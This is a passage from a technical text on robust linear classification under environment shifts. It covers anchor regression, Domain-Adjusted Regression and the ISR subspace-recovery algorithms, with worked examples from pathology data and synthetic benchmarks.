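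## What changes when shifts are limited in size

Fully removing the shifted direction protects against shifts of any size, but in the running example it lowers accuracy from 92.1% to 84.1% when there is no shift. If a new stain can move tumour patches only a small part of the way towards normal tissue, that direction still separates the classes in every hospital, and a classifier that ignores it discards useful information.

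### The best rule for a known limit

Let M_y be the set of means that environments can give class y. Without limits on the shifts, M_y is the whole affine subspace μ_y + span(B_y). With limits, it is a part of that subspace. Assume this part is closed (it includes its boundary), bounded, and convex (it includes the straight segment between any two of its points). As before, the two classes are equally frequent, the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, and environments choose the two means independently. If D is the shortest distance from a point of M_1 to a point of M_2, the lowest worst-case error that any classifier can achieve is Φ(−D/(2σ)).

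The lower bound works as it did for unlimited shifts, with the class means at the closest pair of points, m_1 and m_2.

The rule that attains this error has weight vector w = m_1 − m_2 and a threshold at the midpoint of the closest pair, m_1 and m_2. No other environment is worse, because M_1 and M_2 are convex. If M_1 contained a point m with a lower score than m_1, the segment from m_1 to m would lie in M_1, and points on it near m_1 would be closer to m_2 than m_1 is. This contradicts the choice of m_1 and m_2 as the closest pair. The same argument applies to M_2, so every reachable mean is on the correct side of the boundary and at least D/2 from it.

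Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing via Euclidean Separation*, attribute this observation to Herman Chernoff and state it for two closed convex sets, requiring one to be bounded so that a closest pair exists. Two affine subspaces always have a closest pair, even if neither is bounded, so the earlier result for unlimited shifts is a special case. Guigues and colleagues also extend the upper bound to noise with heavier tails than the Gaussian, such as multivariate Student noise. The bisecting rule's error is then at most the probability that the noise along a single direction exceeds D/2.

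In the running example, let both shifts lie between −r and r. When r is at most 2, the two classes are closest at s = −r and t = 0. The distance between them is then D = √((2 − r)² + 4), and the bisecting rule has weights proportional to (2 − r, 0, 2). The table compares this rule's worst-case accuracy with that of the ERM rule fitted to unshifted data. Full removal guarantees 84.1% accuracy in every row.

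| Limit r | Weight on axis 1 (axis 3 = 1) | Bisecting rule | ERM rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 86.8% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 84.9% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 84.1% | 71.1% |

When the limit is 2 or more, shifts can cancel the first class's whole advantage on axis 1, so full removal is optimal. A limit therefore matters only if it is smaller than the distance between the classes along the shift directions. Even then, the gain over full removal can be small, and at r = 1.5 it is less than one percentage point.

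Convexity is a real restriction. Suppose the second class is always centered at 0 on a line, while the first is centered at −4 or 4, depending on which of two cameras took the picture. The segment between −4 and 4 contains 0, so no linear rule can guarantee better than chance accuracy. But a nonlinear rule that predicts the first class when |x| exceeds 2 misclassifies only about 2% of the first class and 5% of the second.

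### Shifts drawn at random

A hard limit is an odd description of hospitals, whose shifts probably cluster around small values with a few large ones. Suppose instead that each environment draws its shift at random, with variance τ² along a direction, and moves both classes by the same amount. A classifier that sees one example at a time then faces two Gaussian classes with variance σ² + τ² along that direction and σ² elsewhere. The rule with the lowest average error divides each component of the mean difference by the variance in its direction. Compared with the rule for unshifted data, it multiplies the weight along the shifted direction by

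σ²/(σ² + τ²).

This factor is never zero, whereas a hard limit sets the weight to exactly zero once the limit is large enough.

This calculation uses the class means of the running example and a shared random shift along axis 1. With τ = 1, the best weights are (0.5, 0, 1) and give an average accuracy of 89.0%, compared with 87.6% for the ERM rule fitted to unshifted data and 84.1% for full removal. With τ = 3, the best weight on axis 1 falls to 0.1, and the average accuracy is 85.3% with the best weights, 72.7% for ERM and 84.1% for full removal. These averages are over environments, and accuracy can be much lower in a single one. The rule for τ = 1 is right only 75% of the time in an environment where the shift is three standard deviations from its mean.

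ERM can find the shrunken weights on its own if the training data come from very many environments of this kind, because the pooled examples of each class then have the wider distribution and logistic regression fits it. With three hospitals, the pooled data contain only three draws of the shift, so the fitted weight depends on which three shifts were drawn.

When each class has its own random shift, the two classes have different covariance matrices and the best rule is quadratic. If the columns of B_y are perpendicular and have length one, it predicts the class with the smallest value of

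‖x − μ_y‖² − τ²/(σ² + τ²) · ‖B_yᵀ(x − μ_y)‖² + k_y σ² log(1 + τ²/σ²).

At τ = 0 this is the nearest-mean rule. As τ grows, the first two terms approach the squared distance to the affine subspace, and the last term is the penalty, discussed with distance scores, on classes with many shift directions. Pooled logistic regression on the original features has a linear score, so it cannot find this rule no matter how many environments there are.

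### Anchor regression

The best-known method for limited shifts predicts a number instead of a class. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from an "anchor", a variable that influences the data but that nothing else in the system influences. The identity of the environment can serve as one. For a coefficient vector b, the residual of an example is Y − X·b. Let μ_e(b) be the mean residual in environment e, σ_e²(b) its variance there, and w_e the environment's share of the data. Anchor regression minimizes

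Σ_e w_e σ_e²(b) + γ Σ_e w_e μ_e(b)².

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. Larger values of γ penalize coefficients whose predictions are systematically too high in some environments and too low in others. The estimate is easy to compute by centring the data, multiplying the environment means of X and Y by √γ, leaving the deviations from those means unchanged, and running least squares on the result.

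The shift model is a linear causal system in which each feature, the response and any hidden variables are linear functions of one another plus noise. Each environment adds a fixed push, which spreads through the system. A new environment may use any push v whose squared size in every direction is at most γ times the average squared size of the training pushes in that direction. The allowed pushes fill an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the training environments and whose size grows with √γ.

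Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for every b, the objective equals the worst mean squared error over that ellipsoid. The residual is linear in the noise and the push v, so its mean square in a new environment is a constant noise term plus (c·v)², where c depends only on b. In the objective, γ multiplies the average of (c·v)² over the training environments. The condition on v caps (c·v)² at γ times this average, and some permitted push reaches the cap.

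Their example has one feature, X. A hidden variable H affects both X and the outcome Y, the training environments shift X by +1 or −1, and Y = X + 2H + noise. Least squares gives X a coefficient of 5/3, larger than its causal effect of 1, because X is correlated with H. The mean squared errors below follow from their equations.

| Method | Coefficient | No push | Push of √5 ≈ 2.24 | Push of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
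| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Limit of large γ | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The last row shows full removal, whose error is the same for every push size and is higher than necessary when pushes are small. With γ = 5, the method has the lowest possible worst-case error for pushes up to √5, and its worst-case error stays below that of full removal until the push exceeds about 3.46.

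Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, give a formula that shows what the limit does to the coefficients. Environments shift only the features in their model, and a matrix M bounds the mean squared shift in every direction. The best predictor is

β* + (M + Σ_η)⁻¹ Σ_(η,ξ),

where β* is the causal coefficient vector, Σ_η the covariance of the feature noise, and Σ_(η,ξ) its covariance with the noise in the response. The second term is the spurious part of the predictor, and it shrinks towards zero in the directions where M is large. In the example above, M = 5 gives 1 + 2/(5 + 2) ≈ 1.29, the coefficient of anchor regression with γ = 5.

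### From regression to classification

Part of this carries over directly when every environment shifts both classes by the same vector. If the two classes are coded as Y = 1 and Y = −1, with equal frequencies and means m and −m, then the features are mY plus the shift plus noise, which is a linear system of the required kind. Anchor regression on these labels multiplies the weight along a shift direction by σ²/(σ² + γτ²), where τ² is the average squared shift in training. The resulting rule is the best one for random shifts with γ times the training variance.

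The guarantee is for squared error, so it bounds the error rate only loosely. A misclassified example has a squared error of at least 1, so the worst-case squared error is an upper bound on the worst-case error rate. In the running example without shifts, this bound is 33%, while the true error rate is 7.9%.

Label-specific shifts are a more serious obstacle. Any pair of class shifts splits into a common part (half their sum) and an opposite part (half their difference), which moves the two classes apart or together. Only the common part acts like a push, because the opposite part changes how strongly the label affects the features, which the causal system holds fixed. The penalty doesn't account for the opposite part either. If an environment moves one class three units along a direction and the other, equally frequent class three units the opposite way, the mean residual does not change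 for any b, so no value of γ gives extra protection.

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, do not use the causal system. They compare two training environments through their second moments (the average products of all pairs of variables). They then limit how far a new environment's second moments may go beyond the average of the two, in proportion to how much those two differ. The worst squared error over all environments within this limit again equals the average training error plus γ times a penalty. The second moments include the products of features with the label, so they do change when the two classes shift in opposite directions, but the result is still about squared error.

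Logistic loss needs a different residual. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, replace squared error with the negative log-likelihood and the ordinary residual with a "score residual", the slope of an example's log-likelihood with respect to an added constant. For two classes under a logistic model, this is the label, coded 0 or 1, minus its predicted probability. They penalize any correlation between these residuals and the environments. Most of the theory for squared error no longer applies. They prove that when the penalty is very strong, the mean residual stays the same in new environments, provided it depends linearly on the anchor, but they prove nothing about the rest of the residual's distribution. Opposite shifts can also go unpenalized here, since errors on the two classes can cancel in the mean.

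Their test on Boston house prices shows the expected trade-off. They fitted models to 91 towns and predicted prices in the one left out. A stronger penalty improved predictions, up to a point, for the three areas that were hardest to predict (Beacon Hill, Back Bay and the North End), but made them worse for most other towns.

### Domain-Adjusted Regression

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) designed Domain-Adjusted Regression for classification on the frozen features of a trained network. They assume that environments also stretch and rotate the features, and that a learner can undo these changes instead of discarding the directions they affect.

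The method computes the mean μ_e and covariance Σ_e of the features in each training environment, with all classes pooled. It multiplies each environment's features by Σ_e^(−1/2), so that they have the same spread in every direction. It then fits one logistic regression to the adjusted examples from all environments, under the constraint that each environment's adjusted mean must receive the same score for every class. The mean of a future environment is unknown, and a classifier that satisfies this constraint should not need it. The future covariance is also unknown, so the method uses the average of the training adjustments instead. If unlabelled examples from the new environment are available, a user can estimate the covariance directly and drop the constraint.

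In the underlying model, each example has a latent vector z, and environment e turns it into the observed features x = A_e z. The label depends on z through the same coefficients β* in every environment, so predictive invariance holds in the latent space. The mean of z may differ between environments. Under a further assumption about the matrices A_e, they can be recovered from the covariances. The solution is then β* after projecting out the directions in which the training means of z vary. In the logistic case, this holds up to a positive factor, and the proof requires z to be Gaussian.

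The guarantee allows a new environment to deviate by any amount in directions where the training means already varied. In the remaining directions, the adjustment's error must be small enough that β* still predicts better than a constant zero. The mean of z may have length at most ρ. If the adjustment also does not mix the two groups of directions, the worst-case squared error of the predicted log-odds is (1 + ρ²)‖β*‖², and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no other linear predictor does better.

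However, that theorem is only weak support for the method. The permitted adjustment errors can make β* almost useless, so a predictor that always outputs zero has the same worst case, as they acknowledge in their proof. The main reason to use the method is that, in milder environments, it can use directions that full removal would discard.

If the means vary in k directions, k environments in general position are enough to find them all. With fewer, the excess error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of environments, provided that a few directions account for most of the variation.

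Anchor regression has the same objective as the penalty version of Domain-Adjusted Regression for squared loss if all environments have the same feature covariance and the response has mean zero in each. Unlike Domain-Adjusted Regression, anchor regression compares the mean prediction in an environment with the mean response there. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the counterpart of the mean response in logistic regression is the mean log-odds, which has no good estimator, so their constraint uses a fixed target.

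The fixed target causes a problem when label frequencies differ. Suppose the hospitals in the running example shift no features but treat different shares of the first class. The pooled mean then moves along the line between the two class means, and the exact constraint forces the classifier to ignore the only direction that separates the classes. Weighting the classes equally within each environment solves this but does not help with opposite shifts, which leave the pooled mean unchanged. The covariance adjustment is also a poor fit for the label-specific model, in which the noise never changes and the pooled covariance changes only because the class means move relative to each other.

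### Choosing the limit

Using any of these methods requires knowing how far the classes can move, relative to both the noise and the distance between the class means. Training environments give some indication of this. But if a user sets the limit at the largest shift seen in E training environments, and the next environment resembles them, its shift will exceed the limit with probability 1/(E + 1). With three training hospitals, that probability is one in four.

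For jointly Gaussian data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues relate γ to a quantile of the mean squared error across environments. To minimize the 95th percentile of that error, they set γ to the 95th percentile of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, about 3.84. Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation. Neither method can detect whether the next hospital uses a scanner unlike any in the training data.

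A single γ also scales the limit equally in all directions. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example in which 90% of the training data have shifts of size 1 along one axis and 10% have shifts of size 3 along another. The average squared shift is 0.9 on both axes, so covering the rare shifts takes γ = 10. This also protects against shifts of size 3 on the first axis, although no training shift on that axis was that large. Londschien instead penalizes the average over the worst-affected fraction of the data. When that fraction is no larger than the smallest environment's share, the protected set at γ = 1 is the smallest convex set that contains all the training shifts and their mirror images. Londschien also warns that small environments limit the effective γ, because noise in the estimated means acts as an extra penalty. If every environment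 has 20 examples, the effective γ cannot exceed 20.

Setting the limit too low is usually the worse mistake. The rule built for a limit of 1 in the running example has these average accuracies when the first class moves farther than planned:

| Shift s | Rule for limit 1 | Full removal | ERM rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| −1 | 86.8% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| −2 | 80.9% | 84.1% | 71.1% |
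| −4 | 64.0% | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The rule remains more accurate than full removal when shifts modestly exceed the limit, until s is about −1.5. After that its accuracy keeps falling, and it eventually fails completely on the first class. Setting the limit too high lowers accuracy by at most eight points, from 92.1% to 84.1%. Full removal is therefore a sensible default when it leaves the classes well separated and no one can be confident of a limit. If full removal would leave the classes poorly separated, accepting some leakage may be the only way to get a useful classifier. Penalties on matched pairs of examples offer a similar compromise.

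A limit can also be wrong because it is zero in a direction where no training environment revealed a shift. Kostin and colleagues study this case, in which several sets of model parameters fit the training data equally well but imply different worst-case errors in the new environment. They minimize the largest of these errors. On gene-expression data, the advantage of this approach over existing robust methods grew with the share of test data from unseen kinds of environment. The approach still requires a bound on the unseen shifts, which must come from knowledge of the application.

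## Finding the shifted directions from class means and covariances

All the robust rules so far take the shift subspaces as given. A developer has only labelled examples from several environments and has to estimate the subspaces from them. Under the label-specific model, the mean of class y in environment e is m_(e,y) = μ_y + B_y u_(e,y), so the same class in two environments e and f differs by

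m_(e,y) − m_(f,y) = B_y (u_(e,y) − u_(f,y)).

Subtracting the mean of class y in one environment from its mean in another cancels the reference position and leaves a vector in the shift subspace of class y. E environments give at most E − 1 independent differences per class. These differences span the whole subspace if E − 1 is at least its dimension k_y and the shifts point in enough different directions.

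Principal component analysis (PCA) handles all the environments at once. It subtracts the average of the E class means from each mean and finds the perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which the centred means vary. The eigenvalue of each eigenvector is the variance of the means along it. With exact means, the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span the part of the shift subspace that the environments reveal, and every direction in which the class does not shift has eigenvalue zero.

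Environments have to be compared within one class. A difference between the means of two classes contains the signal that the classifier needs. Pooling the classes is no better, because differences in label frequencies between environments move the pooled mean along the direction most useful for classification. Domain-Adjusted Regression has the same problem.

### A case with three environments

In the running example, the first class moves along axis 1 by s and the second along axis 2 by t. We assume the means are known exactly.

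| Environment | s | t | Mean of first class | Mean of second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, −1) |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | (4, 0, 1) | (−1, 2, −1) |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | (−2, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |

Subtracting the first row from the other two gives (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0) for the first class, and (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for the second. Up to scale, B_1 is the column (1, 0, 0) and B_2 is the column (0, 1, 0). PCA gives the same directions, with eigenvalues 6, 0, 0 for the first class and 2/3, 0, 0 for the second. Only axis 3 is perpendicular to both, so projecting out the estimated directions gives the earlier projected rule, which has 84.1% accuracy in every environment.

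Analysing only one class is not enough here. Suppose a developer analyses only the first class, removes axis 1, and fits a linear discriminant to the other two coordinates, pooled over the three environments. In the training data, the second class averages 1 on axis 2 and the first class averages 0, so the discriminant uses that axis. Its weights are −0.75 on axis 2 and 2 on axis 3. Its accuracy on the second class is 86.7% at t = 1 but falls to 26% at t = −4.

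### ISR-Mean

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, built two algorithms on this idea, ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov. Both assume the two-class model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, x = Az_c + Bz_e, where the classes mirror each other and share the matrix B. Let d_c be the number of invariant features and d_s the number of environmental ones, with d = d_c + d_s. ISR-Mean takes labelled examples, the environment of each example, and the number d_s. It has four steps:

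1. In each environment, average the features of the positive examples. Call the result x̄_e.
2. Write these averages as the rows of a matrix with E rows and d columns, and apply PCA to it.
3. Take the d_s eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the shifted directions. Let the rows of P′ be a basis of their orthogonal complement.
4. Fit a logistic regression to P′x, using all training examples of both classes. The classifier is f(x) = w·P′x + b.

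With unlimited data, x̄_e equals Aμ_c + Bμ_e. Centring removes Aμ_c, and the matrix that PCA decomposes is

(1/E) B [Σ_e (μ_e − μ̄)(μ_e − μ̄)ᵀ] Bᵀ,

where μ̄ is the average of the environmental means. If the bracketed matrix has full rank, the product has exactly d_s positive eigenvalues and d_c zeros, and the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span the columns of B. Wang and colleagues prove that the final classifier is then the optimal invariant predictor.

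The theorem for ISR-Mean requires more than d_s environments with unlimited data in each. The columns of A and B together must be linearly independent, and the environmental means must be affinely independent, meaning that no mean is a combination of the others with weights summing to one. The proof needs only that the differences between the means span all d_s dimensions. Requiring affine independence of all the means would limit the number of environments to d_s + 1, because a d_s-dimensional space can't contain more affinely independent points than that. The theorem doesn't restrict how the variances σ_e² differ. ISR-Mean also avoids the local optima that can trap invariant risk minimization, which has a non-convex objective, because standard software solves both the PCA and the logistic regression to the global optimum.

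In this model, the negative class has mean −x̄_e, so it adds no information and the algorithm can ignore it. Ignoring it makes the algorithm fail in the three-environment case above, where each class has its own direction.

With d_s or fewer environments, only E − 1 eigenvalues are positive. The zero eigenvalues then belong both to the invariant directions and to shifted directions that the training environments do not reveal. The 2022 version of the algorithm kept the d_c eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues. When more than d_c eigenvalues are tied at zero, this choice is arbitrary and may discard useful features. In the extended version, Wang and colleagues recommend removing only the E − 1 directions with positive eigenvalues.

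### Reading from the complement

Projecting the data onto the span of A's columns, the directions in which the invariant features appear, gives stable features only if A and B are perpendicular. Otherwise, part of Bz_e falls within that span, and the projected features still shift with the environment. The name "invariant-feature subspace recovery" can be misread as calling for this projection.

In the running example, the unshifted class means differ along (1, 0, 1). Projecting onto that direction gives the ERM rule, which has leakage along axis 1. The safe readout is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to both shift directions and is not parallel to (1, 0, 1).

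The rows of P′ in ISR-Mean are also perpendicular to the shifts. As shown earlier, such a projection removes z_e and preserves all of z_c in the shared-subspace model.

In that model, projection loses nothing even if A is almost parallel to the span of B, because the only noise is in z_c and z_e and shrinks along with the signal. The label-specific model adds noise to every feature, so if the signal is almost parallel to the shifts, the separation Δ after projection is small and accuracy is low, however well the developer has estimated the directions.

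### ISR-Cov and a related algorithm

An environment contributes only one mean per class, so finding many shift directions from means takes many environments. A covariance matrix can reveal all of them at once. In the same two-class model, the covariance of the positive class in environment e is

Σ_e = σ_c² AAᵀ + σ_e² BBᵀ.

ISR-Cov picks two environments with different covariances and subtracts one covariance from the other. The invariant part cancels, which leaves (σ_1² − σ_2²) BBᵀ. This matrix has d_c zero eigenvalues and d_s nonzero ones. The nonzero eigenvalues are negative if the second environment is noisier, so the algorithm keeps the eigenvectors for the d_c eigenvalues smallest in absolute value as P′. It then fits the classifier as before. The theorem requires unlimited data from two environments with σ_1 ≠ σ_2, and the columns of A and B must be linearly independent. The environmental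 means can take any values, including identical ones.

ISR-Cov cannot find the shift directions under the label-specific model as stated, because the noise distribution is the same in every environment and the difference between two covariances of a class is therefore zero. It can find them if the shift varies between examples within an environment, and varies more in some environments than in others, as when the lamps in one museum vary more than those in another. If C_(e,y) is the covariance of these individual shifts, the class has covariance Σ + B_y C_(e,y) B_yᵀ, and the difference between the covariances in two environments again lies in the shift subspace. In the running example, let s vary from example to example with variance 4 in one environment and variance 1 in another. The covariances of the first class then differ by 3 in the entry for axis 1 and by zero everywhere else. Repeating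 this for each class gives label-specific subspaces from as few as two environments.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, describe nearly the same algorithm in an appendix. They also subtract the covariances of one class in two environments and project out the directions in which the covariances differ. Instead of running logistic regression, they compute the weights directly from that class's projected mean μ′ and projected covariance Σ′, as the pseudo-inverse of Σ′ times μ′. One class is enough because of the mirror symmetry. They prove that the result is the optimal invariant predictor, and they allow environmental features to have covariances of any shape, provided that part of each covariance is random. Wang and colleagues, who noticed this algorithm while finishing their own paper, call its assumptions stricter than theirs. But Wang and colleagues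 allow only covariances that are multiples of the identity, so neither set of covariance assumptions contains the other. Both proofs rely on the difference between the two environmental covariances being invertible.

Chen and colleagues do not recommend their two-environment algorithm. They call it "extremely brittle", too dependent on the data model, and impossible to extend to other settings. They mainly propose learning projections in several rounds, each of which matches the class-conditional covariances in a fresh group of environments. This method needs more environments in theory, but they prefer it because developers can apply matching penalties to neural networks and realistic data.

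### ISR-Multiclass

Balasubramaniam, Wang and Zhao (2022), in *Invariant Feature Subspace Recovery for Multi-Class Classification*, dropped the mirror symmetry, so that each class has its own environmental means, which add information about the shared matrix B. Their algorithm, ISR-Multiclass, applies PCA to the means of each class separately and keeps E − 1 eigenvectors per class. It places the eigenvectors from all k classes side by side in a d × (E − 1)k matrix, then uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions its columns share. The algorithm removes the d_s directions with the largest singular values and fits a linear classifier to what is left.

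By the theorem, the algorithm finds exactly d_s positive singular values and recovers the optimal invariant predictor once (E − 1)k is at least d_s. The theorem assumes unlimited data, independent columns in A and B, and environmental means that span as many dimensions as their number allows, up to d_s. The last assumption is slightly too weak, because the differences between environmental means within each class must together span the d_s dimensions. For example, take two classes, two environments and d_s = 2, and let the environmental means be (1, 0) and (2, 0) for the first class and (0, 1) and (1, 1) for the second. The four means span the plane, but both classes move by (1, 0), so the algorithm finds only one direction. Means drawn at random from a continuous distribution will satisfy the stronger condition, so the error matters little within the model.

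A more practical problem is that label-specific shifts can make the algorithm remove an invariant direction. In the three-environment case above, E − 1 is 2, but each class moves in only one direction. Each class's second eigenvector therefore has eigenvalue zero, and PCA can return any direction perpendicular to the class's own shift. If it returns axis 3 for both classes, the stacked matrix has the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Axis 3 then has the largest singular value, √2, against 1 for each of the other two axes, so the algorithm removes axis 3, the only invariant direction.

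This happens because all the stacked eigenvectors have length one, so the singular values measure how many classes share a direction, not how far any class moves along it. When all classes move in the same d_s dimensions and the environments reveal all of these for every class, the true directions get the maximum value, √k, and are kept. A direction that belongs to only one of many classes gets a value near 1, no higher than a meaningless eigenvector gets.

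Keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are clearly positive fixes this, as does stacking the centred means themselves so that large movements get more weight. In the example, either change gives the plane of axes 1 and 2. A developer who wants pairwise rules or distance scores is better off skipping the stacking and keeping a separate subspace for each class.

### Noise in the means and the choice of rank

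The theorems assume exact means. With n examples of a class in each of two environments and independent noise of variance σ² in each feature, the difference between the sample means is the true difference, of length ℓ, plus an error of variance 2σ²/n in every coordinate. These errors add up over the d features. The estimated direction makes an angle θ with the true one, where approximately

tan²θ = 2(d − 1)σ² / (nℓ²).

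Removing an imperfect estimate of a shifted direction still helps. If the classifier's weight vector is the difference between the class means after projection, removing the estimated direction reduces leakage along the true direction to about sin²θ of its original size on average, where θ is the angle between the two directions. The following values are for 512 features and class means that differ by three noise standard deviations.

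| Examples per class and environment | Angle | Leakage that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47° | 53% |
| 1,000 | 19° | 10% |
| 10,000 | 6° | 1% |

Some real groups are smaller than any of these. The Waterbirds training set, which Wang and colleagues use, has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. With the same number of features and the same shift, 56 examples would give an angle of about 45° even if the other environment had unlimited data.

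Noise also makes it hard to count the shift directions. In theory their number equals the number of positive eigenvalues, but with finite data all E − 1 eigenvalues are positive, even for a class that doesn't shift between environments. With three environments, 1,000 examples in each and 512 features of unit noise, sampling error alone produces two eigenvalues of about 0.17. The first class in the worked case would stand out with its eigenvalue of 6, but a class that shifts by only a few tenths would not. One can estimate the noise level by shuffling the environment labels within a class and recomputing the eigenvalues, then keep only the directions whose original eigenvalues exceed the shuffled ones.

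Wang and colleagues tune d_s when they apply ISR-Cov to real data. For ISR-Mean they set it to 1, because their datasets have two environments and two means give only one difference. They also shrink the features along the estimated directions instead of deleting them. Tuning d_s requires validation examples for which the spurious relation fails, because on ordinary validation data from the training environments, a classifier scores higher when it uses shifted directions that still predict the label there.

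Too large a rank can also discard useful features. Each additional environment can add shift directions but never removes any, so one unusual hospital may force the classifier to give up a feature that works in all the others. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the same problem in learned representations, where requiring invariance across more environments shrinks the invariant subspace and may discard predictive information that only some of them share.

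### When covariances change too little or in the wrong places

ISR-Cov is more sensitive to noise than ISR-Mean because it has to estimate a whole matrix. If the two environments have nearly equal covariances, the difference between the estimates is mostly sampling error. With 10 features of unit variance and 10,000 examples per environment, the eigenvalues of this error are below about 0.1 in magnitude, so a rise in variance from 1 to 1.5 is easy to detect. With 512 features and 1,000 examples per environment, they range from about -2.2 to 2.2, so the same rise cannot be detected.

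Wang and colleagues therefore use a more robust version in their experiments, which runs ISR-Cov on many pairs of environments, up to E(E − 1)/2, and averages the resulting invariant subspaces. This average is the *flag mean*, the subspace that minimizes the sum of squared sines of its principal angles with the given subspaces. It is easy to compute because, as *Rapid Grassmannian Averaging with Chebyshev Polynomials* (2024) notes for subspaces of equal dimension, one can average their projection matrices and take the leading eigenvectors.

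The flag mean weights bad pairs of environments as heavily as good ones. If two pairs return the correct line in a plane and a third returns a line 60° away, the flag mean is off by 15°. In *The Flag Median and FlagIRLS*, Mankovich, King and colleagues (2022) propose minimizing the sum of the distances instead of the sum of their squares. In this example, their flag median is exactly the correct line. They compute it by repeatedly taking a weighted flag mean, with lower weights on subspaces far from the current estimate. It was more robust to outliers in their experiments, but they have no proof that the procedure converges. Leaving out pairs whose covariances barely differ is a simpler precaution.

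ISR-Cov can fail when the covariance of the invariant features also changes between environments, and more data cannot fix this. Suppose one hospital has a noisier scanner, which raises the variance on axis 3 of the running example from 1 to 1.5. The sign of the third coordinate is still right 79% of the time at that hospital, and no other rule is safe against unlimited shifts. But the covariance difference now has a nonzero entry for axis 3, so ISR-Cov may classify that axis as shifted. If the scanner adds noise to every feature, the covariance difference has no zero eigenvalues. Averaging over pairs of hospitals does not help if most pairs include the noisy one.

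ISR-Mean tolerates changes in a feature's variance within a class but not in its mean, even when the feature is useful. If one hospital sees larger tumours, the mean of a good size feature moves within the tumour class, and PCA will count it as a shifted direction. The relation between tumour size and diagnosis may still be the same everywhere, so predictive invariance can hold where class-conditional invariance fails. Wong and Gleason (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, study how such changes affect methods that rely on predictive invariance. They found that existing methods either did not learn an invariant model, even on linear Gaussian data, or needed a lot of data to do so. Their method reweights the training examples before comparing losses across environments. ISR has no such correction, so a developer has to judge whether a change in a class mean comes from the scanner or the patients.

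### Results on synthetic data

Wang and colleagues tested ISR on benchmark problems from *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021). Each problem has five invariant and five spurious features, and 10,000 examples per environment. Shuffling the spurious features across examples in the test data breaks their relation to the label. This is milder than the worst case, where the relation reverses. An "oracle" trained on shuffled data shows the best achievable result.

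In one problem, cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, and the animal features are a hundred times weaker than the background features. In another, the spurious class means are drawn afresh for each environment and separate the classes much better than the invariant ones do. With three environments, Aubin and colleagues measured these error rates, given here as the range over the environments:

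| Problem | ERM | Invariant risk minimization | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | 40–47% | 42–50% | 0% |
| Random spurious means | 47–48% | 48–49% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues varied the number of environments from 2 to 10 and repeated every run with 50 random seeds. On the cows and camels problem, both ISR algorithms matched the oracle with only a few environments. This is probably because the mean of the cows' background features moves along a single line as the share of cows on grass changes (95%, 97% and 99% in the first three environments), so two environments are enough to identify that line.

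On the problem with random spurious means, ISR-Mean matched the oracle once it had more than five environments, as the theorem predicts, while the competing methods needed more environments. Five means in a five-dimensional spurious space give only four independent differences, so one spurious direction remains along which the means of all five training environments are equal. The classifier uses this direction because it appears invariant and separates the classes. The mean of a sixth environment generally differs along it.

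The original version of this problem has equal noise in all environments, so it cannot test ISR-Cov. Wang and colleagues made a variant in which the noise level of the spurious features varies between 0.1 and 0.3, and ISR-Cov matched the oracle with two or more environments. Randomly rotating all the features did not change the thresholds, because PCA does not depend on the choice of axes.

The extended paper tests ISR-Multiclass on a similar problem with two to seven classes and again five spurious features. The algorithm reached the lowest achievable error with about three environments when there were three classes, and with two environments when there were more than five classes. ERM and ISR-Mean, which used only one class, had higher errors when there were few environments.

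These experiments confirm the theorems at realistic sample sizes, but only for ten features and data that satisfy the assumptions. The multi-class problem also has all classes shifting in the same five dimensions, so it does not test the label-specific case in which stacking unit-length eigenvectors can fail.

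## How many environments and samples are needed

In the synthetic test with five spurious dimensions, ISR-Mean failed with five environments and succeeded with six. The same threshold appears in different forms throughout the theory of learning from several environments.

### The counting rule

The exact means of a class in E environments give at most E − 1 independent differences, so it takes at least r + 1 environments to reveal r shift directions. That number is also enough if the shifts are in general position, meaning that the r differences between means are linearly independent. The number of features doesn't affect this requirement, so a class with three shift directions needs four environments whether the network outputs 50 features or 5,000.

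If the label-specific model holds exactly, no method can identify the full shift subspace from r or fewer training environments. When E is at most r, some direction v in the shift subspace is perpendicular to all the differences between the class's means, so the class has the same mean position along v in every training environment. Because the noise is also the same in every environment, the training data have exactly the distribution they would have if the class never moved along v. A classifier that uses v may therefore fail in a new environment, while ignoring v may discard a useful feature. Choosing between these risks requires knowledge from outside the training data.

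Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, so the class means can reveal at most two directions of shift for tumour patches and two for normal ones. If stain, scanner and slide thickness each shifted the tumour patches in an independent direction, the class means would miss one dimension of that shift.

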